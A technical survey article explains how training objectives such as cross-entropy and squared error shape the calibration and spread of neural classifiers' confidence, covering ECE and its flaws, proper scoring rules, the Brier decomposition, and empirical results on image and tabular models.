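# How training objectives affect confidence calibration and confidence spread in neural classifiers

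## Confidence, calibration and spread: what they are and how they are measured

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one of a set of classes. It may name the animal in a photograph or predict a disease from patient data. A language model answering a multiple-choice question also acts as a classifier. With each answer, a classifier gives a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the probability that the answer is right. A hospital can use confidence to send doubtful scans to a radiologist, and a company can use it to decide which automated replies a person should check.

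Whether the number can be read that way depends largely on the training objective, which is the loss that training minimizes or the reward that it maximizes. The objective affects both the calibration and the spread of confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If calibration is perfect, 80% of the answers given confidence 0.8 are right. Spread is how much confidence varies from one input to the next. Meteorologists were already scoring probability forecasts in 1950. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) traces the current surge of interest in calibration to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues on miscalibrated deep networks, and counts 82 major measures of calibration.

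### Where the confidence comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the most probable class, and its confidence is usually defined as the probability of that class, here 0.67. With $K$ classes, the highest probability is at least $1/K$, so under this definition a two-class classifier's confidence is never below 0.5.

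A network can also have a confidence head, a separate output trained to predict whether the answer is right. For example, the test network in *Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision* (Nair and Sinaga, 2025) has shared layers that feed one output that chooses between two classes and another that produces a number between 0 and 1. The head has its own weights and its own term in the loss. Its number may differ from the network's top probability on the same input, and it can go below $1/K$.

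Language models can also state their confidence in writing along with the answer, such as an integer from 0 to 100. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) train models to do this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, using a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated number. The model generates that number as text, and nothing in the architecture makes it match the softmax probabilities, so a finding about one kind of confidence should be tested again before it is applied to another.

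### Calibration and its error

Let $c$ be the confidence in an answer and let $o$ be the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy, $a$, is the average of $o$. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid c=v\,]=v$$

for every value $v$ that occurs. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain the practical appeal with a forecast of rain. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 0.1 and getting caught without one costs 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry the umbrella whenever it is at least 0.1. The same rule remains the best use of any calibrated forecast, even a crude one, so the user can treat the forecast as if it were the truth.

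Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so, as Lane points out, only a confidence of exactly 0 or 1 can match it. For classifiers with more than two classes, Lane distinguishes calibration of the top answer, of each class separately, and of the whole vector of probabilities. A classifier can be calibrated on its top answer and still assign wrong probabilities to the other classes, which matters if one of them is a dangerous disease. Most published results concern the top answer.

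To measure the error, researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as the measure that scientific papers usually report, and adds the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for users who cannot afford one badly wrong region. A plot of bin accuracy against bin confidence is a reliability diagram, and perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal.

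ECE is unsigned, so it does not show the direction of miscalibration. Calibration bias, which is accuracy minus mean confidence, is negative for an overconfident classifier and positive for an underconfident one. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers at four levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
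| 0.70 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

Accuracy is 0.77 and mean confidence is 0.795, so the bias is −0.025. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.065. The ECE is larger because it averages absolute gaps, whereas the bias averages signed gaps, so underconfidence at the bottom of the scale offsets some of the overconfidence at the top. A classifier can therefore have zero bias and still be seriously miscalibrated, but its ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of its bias.

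### Proper scoring rules

ECE is computed over a set of answers, but a scoring rule compares a single stated probability $c$ with a single outcome $o$, which makes it suitable as a training loss. The Brier score is the squared difference $(c-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Log loss is $-\log c$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. Tan and colleagues write the same rules as rewards for right and wrong answers, respectively: $-(1-c)^2$ and $-c^2$ for Brier, and $\ln c$ and $\ln(1-c)$ for log loss.

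If the true probability of being right is $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $c=p$ and nowhere else. The expected log loss, $-p\log c-(1-p)\log(1-c)$, has derivative $-p/c+(1-p)/(1-c)$, and that too is zero only at $c=p$. A score whose expected value is best at the true probability is a proper scoring rule. It is strictly proper if no other statement does as well. Brier and log loss are both strictly proper, and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is log loss applied to the class labels.

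Some sensible-looking scores are not strictly proper. The absolute difference $|c-o|$ has expected value $p+c(1-2p)$, which is linear in $c$. For any $p$ above one half, this is lowest at $c=1$, so training a model to minimize it favors full confidence even when $p=0.6$. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence, is proper but not strictly proper, because every stated confidence earns the same expected reward.

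Log loss penalizes extreme mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at confidence 1 has a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log loss.

### Splitting the Brier score

An average Brier score mixes several things together, and a decomposition that goes back to the meteorologist Murphy in 1973 takes them apart. Let $q(c)$ be the actual accuracy among answers with confidence $c$. At each level of confidence the formula above applies with $q(c)$ in the place of $p$, so the average score is

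$$\mathbb{E}[(c-o)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(c-q(c))^2]+\mathbb{E}[q(c)(1-q(c))].$$

Since $q(c)$ averages to $a$, the last term equals $a(1-a)-\mathrm{Var}(q(c))$, which gives

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-q(c))^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q(c))}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Miscalibration is like ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how far the confidence levels separate answers that are mostly right from answers that are less often right. Uncertainty depends only on the accuracy, so changing the confidence does not affect it. For the 100 answers in the table, miscalibration is 0.0058, resolution is 0.0121 and uncertainty is 0.1771, which gives a Brier score of 0.0058 − 0.0121 + 0.1771 = 0.1708.

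The same split works for every proper loss. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) credit the general result to Bröcker and describe the miscalibration term equivalently as the amount the loss would fall if each confidence were replaced by the best possible substitute. In the example, the substitutes are 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, which lower the Brier score to 0.1650. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) state that, for a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such replacement of its outputs lowers the expected loss.

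### Confidence spread and its ceiling

The usual measure of confidence spread is the standard deviation of $c$ over the inputs. Nair and Sinaga call it diversity, and require a good classifier to have both an ECE below 0.1 and a standard deviation above 0.15. These two requirements depend on each other and on the classifier's accuracy.

Suppose the confidence is exactly calibrated. Its mean must then equal the accuracy, $\mathbb{E}[c]=a$. Because $c$ lies between 0 and 1, $c^2\le c$, and so $\mathbb{E}[c^2]\le a$. Hence

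$$\mathrm{Var}(c)=\mathbb{E}[c^2]-a^2\le a-a^2=a(1-a).$$

Equality requires every confidence to be 0 or 1, so that confidence separates all the classifier's right answers from all its wrong ones. The decomposition gives the same bound. Under perfect calibration $q(c)=c$, so the variance of confidence equals the resolution, which cannot exceed the uncertainty term because the Brier score would then be negative.

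If confidence is exactly calibrated, its standard deviation can be at most 0.224 at 94.7% accuracy, which is the accuracy of Nair and Sinaga's baseline network on a two-class toy problem, and at most 0.0995 at 99%. Their networks exceed 99% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, so an exactly calibrated classifier cannot meet a requirement of 0.15 there. A classifier could meet it only by using some of the permitted ECE of 0.1, that is, by giving some answers the wrong confidence.

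The upper limit on spread is even lower for top probabilities, because they have a minimum value $m$. Since $(1-c)(c-m)\ge 0$, taking averages gives $\mathrm{Var}(c)\le(1-a)(a-m)$. For two classes, $m=0.5$, and the limit on the standard deviation becomes 0.154 at 94.7% accuracy and 0.07 at 99%. A narrow spread of confidence in an accurate classifier may therefore not be a fault, since most of its answers should have a confidence near 1.

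### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Spread and perfect calibration are each easy to achieve without making confidence useful. Confidences drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.289, which is more than most trained classifiers show, but they carry no information about the answers. A classifier that assigns its overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, because its single confidence level matches its accuracy, but that number can't help anyone choose which answers to check.

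Such a user needs a ranking, which is commonly measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence of a calibrated classifier would make it underconfident without changing its AUROC. The table applies the measures to the 100 answers above under four assignments of confidence. The values for the random assignment are expectations.

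| Confidence given to the 100 answers | ECE | Calibration bias | Standard deviation | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.065 | −0.025 | 0.172 | 0.672 | 0.171 |
| Actual accuracy of each group | 0 | 0 | 0.110 | 0.672 | 0.165 |
| 0.77 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.177 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 0.323 | +0.27 | 0.289 | 0.5 | 0.333 |

Correcting the original values to the groups' actual accuracies reduces the standard deviation by more than a third without worsening the ranking, because the original values varied more than the accuracies did. The same correction would increase the spread of a classifier whose confidence varied too little. The constant 0.77 has a lower ECE than the original values but a higher Brier score, because it has no resolution.

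Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, ran this comparison on a real system. They took a widely used image classifier, a vision transformer with 85.14% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, and estimated its accuracy from 10,000 images. They then used that estimate as the confidence for every answer on the other 40,000. The ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, whereas temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one fitted number, reduced it only to 2.59%. Accuracy did not change, so the constant would have looked best in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE. But log loss rose from 0.65 to 1.45, and the Brier score over all classes rose from 0.227 to 0.275. Part of that rise occurred because the remaining probability was shared equally among the 999 other classes. Chidambaram and Ge note that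 the problem also shows up in AUROC, which does not depend on how the remaining probability is shared.

Their survey of earlier work found several influential papers that reported little beyond accuracy and ECE. They do not dispute those papers' findings, many of which others have since confirmed. They recommend reporting a proper score alongside any calibration error. Work on spread should also report an AUROC.

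### Known faults of ECE

ECE depends on the number and placement of the bins. Wide bins can hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which confidence is 1/4 or 3/4 with equal frequency, and the outcome is a fair coin flip independent of confidence. The true calibration error is 1/4, but with a single bin, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 1/2, so the measured error is zero.

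Narrow bins have the opposite problem. Each holds few answers, so its accuracy fluctuates by chance, and because ECE takes the absolute value of every gap, these fluctuations add up instead of cancelling. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) treats the number of bins as a trade-off between these two errors. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) calculate the chance error for a perfectly calibrated predictor whose confidence is uniform between 0 and 1. With $K$ equal bins and $n$ answers, the squared version of binned ECE averages about $K/(6n)$, although the true value is zero. For 10 bins and 100 answers that is 0.017, equivalent to a typical gap of about 0.13, so an ECE of 0.1 on a small test set may be entirely due to chance. With 10,000 answers the typical gap shrinks to 0.013.

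These errors are large enough to reverse comparisons between models. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better calibrated.

Calibration error is still difficult to estimate without bins. If confidence varies continuously, hardly any two answers share the same value, and one outcome gives almost no information about the accuracy at that value. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that for any estimator of squared ECE, there is some distribution of data on which its average is off by at least $v(1-v)/2$, where $v$ is a value in the middle of an interval of possible confidences. At $v=0.5$ this bound is 0.125, and more data do not reduce it. Estimation succeeds only if we assume that accuracy changes in a reasonably regular way with confidence,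 which is usually plausible for trained networks.

The remaining fault is that ECE is discontinuous by definition. Suppose a classifier faces two equally common questions and always gets one right and the other wrong. If its confidence is 0.5 on both, its ECE is zero. If its confidence is instead 0.501 on the question it gets right and 0.499 on the other, each level of confidence has an accuracy of 1 or 0, and the true ECE jumps to 0.499. Gopalan and Hu, and Błasiok and colleagues, both use this example to show the discontinuity. With binning, the measured error after this change depends on the number of bins. An even number of equal-width bins puts a boundary at 0.5 and gives an error near one half, while an odd number puts both answers in the middle bin and gives zero. The same change raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 1, so the true ECE rises just as the confidence becomes informative.

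### Alternatives to ECE

Some remedies still use bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which chooses the largest number of bins for which accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Błasiok and colleagues suggest shifting all the bin boundaries by the same random amount and adding the average bin width to the resulting calibration error.

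Their main proposal starts from a different question: how far would one have to move the confidences, on average, to reach a perfectly calibrated predictor? This distance from calibration is tiny in the two-question example, as common sense requires. It is also hard to compute. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves the exact problem NP-hard, which rules out an efficient general algorithm under standard assumptions. Smooth calibration error is a practical stand-in:

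$$\mathrm{smCE}=\sup_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}[(o-c)\,\eta(c)]$$

The supremum runs over weight functions $\eta$ with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. Without the slope limit, the formula gives ECE, because the best weight is +1 wherever the classifier is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident. With the limit, the weight cannot jump from −1 to +1 between 0.499 and 0.501, so the error in the example is about 0.0005 instead of 0.499.

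Even when the distance from calibration is small, people who act on the confidence can make bad decisions, since a shift from 0.499 to 0.501 can flip a decision. Gopalan and Hu describe calibration decision loss, the most that any decision-maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose by trusting the confidence. It lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, so a low ECE limits this loss. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) seek a measure that one can both estimate from data and rely on for decisions. Their cutoff calibration error checks calibration over intervals of confidence. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) finds that the guarantee from cutoff calibration error covers only decision rules that move in one direction as confidence rises, and offers another measure, SCDL, without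 that restriction.

Other recent work keeps ECE but tries to estimate it more accurately. Chatterjee and Barber sort the answers by confidence, multiply the error $o-c$ of each answer by that of its neighbour, and average the products. Neighbours have nearly the same confidence, but the chance parts of their errors are independent, so on average these cancel and leave the square of the shared miscalibration. On four sentiment classifiers applied to Amazon and Yelp reviews, this estimate, called rankECE, came closer to the reference value than binned estimates did. The reference value was itself a bias-corrected binned estimate, though it was computed from 50,000 reviews.

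Berta and colleagues instead fit a correction to part of the test data and measure how much it improves a suitable loss on the rest. A poor correction can only make the estimate too low on average. They tested the method on 176 two-class classifiers with simulated labels, for which they knew the true error. Most estimators that used the same data for fitting and measuring were too high in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. For ordinary, unsquared calibration error, there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the default version and ECE with 15 equally filled bins. ECE with such bins is often good enough when the test set is large. The new method also measures overconfidence and underconfidence separately, whereas a single bias figure can hide them when they offset each other.

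*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points to the Brier score as an alternative that needs no bins. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so a more accurate classifier can have a better score with worse calibration. Its advantage is that it is proper, whereas existing calibration measures can reward misreporting, as *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) notes. That paper also proves that, for forecasts made one after another, no calibration measure can be perfectly truthful and also meet other basic requirements.

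On a small test set, ECE can favor a classifier whose confidences have no spread. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers, of which 50 each have a 0.9 probability of being right and 50 each have a 0.5 probability. If it reports those probabilities, its expected ECE is about 0.045, due to chance alone. If it reports 0.7 for every answer, it no longer distinguishes the two groups, but its expected ECE falls to about 0.033, because accuracy fluctuates less in one group of 100 than in two groups of 50. A training method chosen for its low ECE may therefore have achieved it by reducing spread.

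## How cross-entropy and squared error set confidence

Most classifiers are trained to minimize cross-entropy, and some to minimize squared error, which is the Brier score applied to every class. Both losses are strictly proper, so with unlimited data the loss is lowest when the network outputs the true probability of each class. On a finite training set, however, it is lowest when the network is fully confident in every training label. A network's calibration depends largely on which of these two situations its training resembles.

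### The confidence at the minimum

Suppose that inputs of a certain kind belong to class $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and that the network assigns the class probability $p_k$. The expected cross-entropy is

$$-\sum_k \pi_k\log p_k=-\sum_k \pi_k\log \pi_k+\sum_k \pi_k\log\frac{\pi_k}{p_k}.$$

The network cannot change the first term. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $p_k=\pi_k$ for every class and positive otherwise. The expected squared error, $\sum_k(p_k-\pi_k)^2+\sum_k\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$, is smallest at the same point.

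At this minimum, a network's confidence equals the largest $\pi_k$, so it is perfectly calibrated. The spread of its confidence then depends on the data, and is wide if some inputs are ambiguous and others are clear, but almost zero if nearly every input is clear.

However, $\pi_k$ can rarely be estimated from a training set, because a photograph usually appears there once, with one label, so the observed frequency of that label for that photograph is 1. A network flexible enough to treat each photograph separately can always lower its training loss by moving the label's probability closer to 1, even if people would disagree about the label.

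### The gradients

Training adjusts the logits according to the derivative of the loss. Let $y_k$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The derivative of softmax is $\partial p_j/\partial z_k=p_j(\mathbf{1}[j=k]-p_k)$, which gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_k}=p_k-y_k,\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{SE}}}{\partial z_k}=2p_k\Bigl[(p_k-y_k)-\sum_j p_j(p_j-y_j)\Bigr].$$

The cross-entropy gradient is the error in the probability. The squared-error gradient has an extra factor of $p_k$, because softmax is flat where a probability is close to 0 or 1. When a network puts nearly all its probability on a wrong class, $p_k$ is close to 0 for the true class, so training barely raises that class's logit. For the wrong class, the two terms in the bracket are both close to 1 and cancel, so training barely lowers its logit. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because the slope of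 the logarithm, $1/p_k$, grows as fast as softmax flattens.

With two classes, each loss depends only on the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the other class's logit. The gradient with respect to the margin has size $1-p_y$ for cross-entropy and $2p_y(1-p_y)^2$ for the squared error $(1-p_y)^2$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the true class.

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy gradient | Squared-error gradient |
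|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

When the network confidently predicts a class other than the label, a mislabeled example therefore produces a nearly maximal gradient under cross-entropy but a small one under squared error. Squared error also slows learning from correctly labeled examples that the network gets wrong. At the start of training, when each of $K$ classes has a probability of about $1/K$, the squared-error gradient on the true class's logit is only $2/K$ times the cross-entropy gradient, or one hundredth of it with 200 classes.

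### What happens once the training set is fitted

The gradients of cross-entropy and squared error do not reach zero at any finite margin. Once a network classifies every training item correctly, multiplying all its logits by 1.1 changes none of its answers but still lowers its training loss, so training keeps widening the margins.

Consider a two-class model that is right on all its training items and on 90% of test items, and suppose that on every item the logit of its chosen class exceeds the other by $s$. Its confidence is always $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The training cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, which falls toward zero as $s$ grows and has no minimum. The test cross-entropy is

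$$0.9\ln(1+e^{-s})+0.1\ln(1+e^{s})=\ln(1+e^{-s})+0.1\,s.$$

Its derivative, $0.1-1/(1+e^{s})$, is zero at $e^s=9$, or $s\approx2.2$. There the confidence is 0.90 and matches the accuracy.

| Margin $s$ | Confidence | Training cross-entropy | Test cross-entropy | Test squared error | Calibration bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 0.119 | +0.169 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.090 | 0 |
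| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.507 | 0.099 | −0.093 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 0.100 | −0.100 |

Accuracy is 90% in every row. As the margin grows past the optimum, the test cross-entropy rises slowly at first and then by nearly 0.1 per unit of margin. The whole increase comes from the wrong answers. The test squared error is lowest at the same optimum, but it cannot exceed 0.1 at larger margins.

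Squared error also widens the margins more slowly than cross-entropy does, because its gradient shrinks faster as the true class's probability approaches 1. If gradient descent acted directly on a single margin, starting from zero, the margin would eventually grow like $\ln t$ under cross-entropy and like $\tfrac12\ln t$ under squared error, where $t$ is training time. By the time cross-entropy had brought the confidence to 0.9999, squared error would have brought it to 0.995. In a real network, items share weights, so this is only a rough guide.

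Logit growth can also reduce the spread of confidences by pushing them toward 1. Suppose half of the items have a margin of 1 and half have a margin of 3. Their confidences are 0.731 and 0.953, with a standard deviation of 0.111. Tripling the logits raises the confidences to 0.953 and 0.9999 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.024. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the items doesn't change.

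### The overconfident networks of 2017 to 2021

Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared LeNet, an older five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.53%, against 4.85% for LeNet. Across 19 combinations of network and dataset, the ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. It was below 1% in two cases, on house numbers and Reuters news articles, where the networks made few errors.

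To look for causes, they varied one feature of a network at a time. Calibration worsened as they added layers or widened them, and when they added batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, and kept improving it well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. They described these only as associations, but the results fit the account above, since a larger network can fit its training set more completely and weight decay restrains the growth of the logits.

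In their training curves for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the test loss began to rise after a scheduled cut in the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting the loss while still getting better at choosing the class, so anyone who selected models by accuracy would have kept the overconfident one.

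Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer ResNet with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of similar photographs, and tracked right and wrong test answers separately. After epoch 150, the average loss on right answers kept falling, and the wrong answers alone accounted for the rise in test loss. The output probabilities became more concentrated for both groups, so the network's confidence in its wrong answers also increased. They attribute this to growing weights, because cross-entropy reaches its minimum on the training set only as the weights become infinite.

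They also trained networks on squared error, which allows a direct comparison of the two losses. The table gives six of their eleven pairs.

| Dataset and network | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, squared error | Test error, cross-entropy | Test error, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52% | 6.52% | 23.30% | 23.39% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 19.05% | 7.88% | 22.73% | 25.10% |
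| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.35% | 1.82% | 4.95% | 5.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32% | 4.44% | 49.81% | 53.20% |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 17.92% | 13.58% | 26.68% | 27.06% |
| Movie-review sentiment, Tree-LSTM | 7.37% | 9.01% | 12.85% | 12.85% |

Squared error had the lower ECE in ten of the eleven pairs, all except the movie reviews. It also had higher test error in eight. The largest loss of accuracy was on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The weak early gradient should hurt most there, although the experiment did not test this explanation. Most of the difference in calibration came from the scale of the logits. After temperature scaling, cross-entropy had the lower ECE in seven of the eleven pairs.

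Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, found the same pattern with a 32-layer ResNet. Training with cross-entropy gave an ECE of 19.53% on CIFAR-100, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.35%. These networks were far too confident overall, but their relative confidences were still informative.

Stopping training early can improve calibration, but it lowers accuracy. When Mukhoti and colleagues chose the cross-entropy checkpoint with the best validation ECE, calibration on the test set improved, but test error rose considerably.

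A classifier can become overconfident without fitting its training set perfectly. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a proof by Bai and colleagues that overparameterization, or having more parameters than the data can determine, is not the only cause of overconfidence.

### Newer and pretrained classifiers

Calibration results from 2017 are a poor guide to current models. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image classifiers of the time were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the difference, and they concluded that architecture was a major factor.

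Some later models are underconfident rather than overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared six image classifiers on ImageNet and found this consistently in the three newest designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

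Plain cross-entropy does not explain this underconfidence, because minimizing it produces calibrated confidence with unlimited data and overconfidence when the model memorizes its training set. Pretraining on a larger image collection cannot be the whole explanation either, since the older vision transformer was also pretrained this way. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization as possible causes, but did not separate their effects. Regularization is a plausible cause because some common forms, such as label smoothing, are designed to limit confidence.

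On altered or newly collected images, accuracy usually falls by more than confidence does. This made the older models more overconfident, and their ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 on ImageNet-V2, a fresh sample of similar photographs. The newer models started out underconfident, so the same change happened to bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, and their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037.

The pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the designs on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, in datasets of 780 to 109,309 images. The convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet, were better calibrated than the transformers, regardless of generation. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose along with classification error, as it had in older models.

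Pretraining does seem to improve calibration in a broader comparison. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks, some from random weights and some by fine-tuning foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data for reuse. The fine-tuned classifiers were better calibrated, both on data like the training set and on shifted data, which came from other hospitals, places or image styles. After a further test, the researchers attributed the gain on shifted data to pretraining and not to model size. This goes further than Minderer and colleagues did, but they asked what separates families of strong models, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues asked whether pretraining helps on a modest task dataset.

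The counterpart for tabular data is a tabular foundation model, which takes the labeled rows as input along with the row to be classified and predicts without further training. TabPFN, the best-known example, learned to do this from so many computer-generated tables that it had little opportunity to memorize any one of them. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average ECE over 49 datasets of 0.043 for TabPFN and 0.042 for a similar model, TabICL. *TabTune* (2025) reports an ECE below 0.05 for TabPFN, with and without fine-tuning, and often above 0.08 for ensembles of decision trees.

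These models also work on features that another network has extracted from images or text. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), six of seven tabular models had a lower ECE on such features than the best conventional classifier. The best two had an ECE of 0.019, compared with 0.037 for nearest neighbors.

In the mechanistic study, the researchers replaced TabICL's output layer with a simple rule that compares each row's internal features with a typical example of each class. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.864 to 0.854, but the ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.463. Good internal features were therefore not enough for good calibration, which evidently depended on the trained output layer.

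All these evaluations compared confidence with observed labels, which makes small errors hard to measure on small datasets. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) instead simulated patients whose true risk was known, and preregistered its analysis. It tested three current models and concluded that none was a shortcut to calibrated risk prediction. Earlier clinical studies it reviews reported good calibration for TabPFN on some tasks, but worse calibration for rare outcomes.

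### When minimizing a loss yields calibration

No real network reaches the true class probabilities, yet some are well calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues explain that a trained network is well calibrated when adjusting its outputs with a simple function would barely lower the loss.

For a two-class predictor with output $v$, they allow adjustments of the form $v\mapsto v+\eta(v)$, where $\eta$ has a slope of at most 1 and the result stays between 0 and 1. The post-processing gap, pGap, is the largest reduction in expected squared error that any such adjustment achieves. It is closely tied to the smooth calibration error, smCE, defined earlier:

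$$\mathrm{smCE}^2\le \mathrm{pGap}\le 2\,\mathrm{smCE}.$$

The proof is short. Let $y$ be the label, coded 0 or 1. Adding $\eta(v)$ to the output reduces the expected squared error by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-v)\eta(v)]-\mathbb{E}[\eta(v)^2].$$

The first expectation is at most smCE and the second is never negative, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, take any weight function $\eta$ allowed in the definition of smCE, let $\beta=\mathbb{E}[(y-v)\eta(v)]$, and add $\beta\eta(v)$ instead. The reduction is then at least $2\beta^2-\beta^2=\beta^2$, and clipping the result to $[0,1]$ cannot make it smaller. Choosing $\eta$ to maximize $\beta$ gives the lower bound $\mathrm{smCE}^2$.

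A predictor is therefore nearly calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment can reduce its loss by much. If such adjustments can reduce the loss by at most 0.0001, smCE is at most 0.01. If we treat confidence as the prediction and a right answer as the outcome, the earlier example meets the lower bound with equality. At $s=5$, smCE is 0.0933, and lowering the confidence to 0.90 reduces the squared error by 0.0087, which is 0.0933 squared.

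The cross-entropy version adjusts the logit by up to 4 in either direction, again with a slope of at most 1. The bounds become $2\,\mathrm{smCE}_*^2\le\mathrm{pGap}_*\le4\,\mathrm{smCE}_*$, where the stars mark quantities computed on logits. Since smCE is never larger than $\mathrm{smCE}_*$, a small gap in cross-entropy also guarantees a small ordinary smCE.

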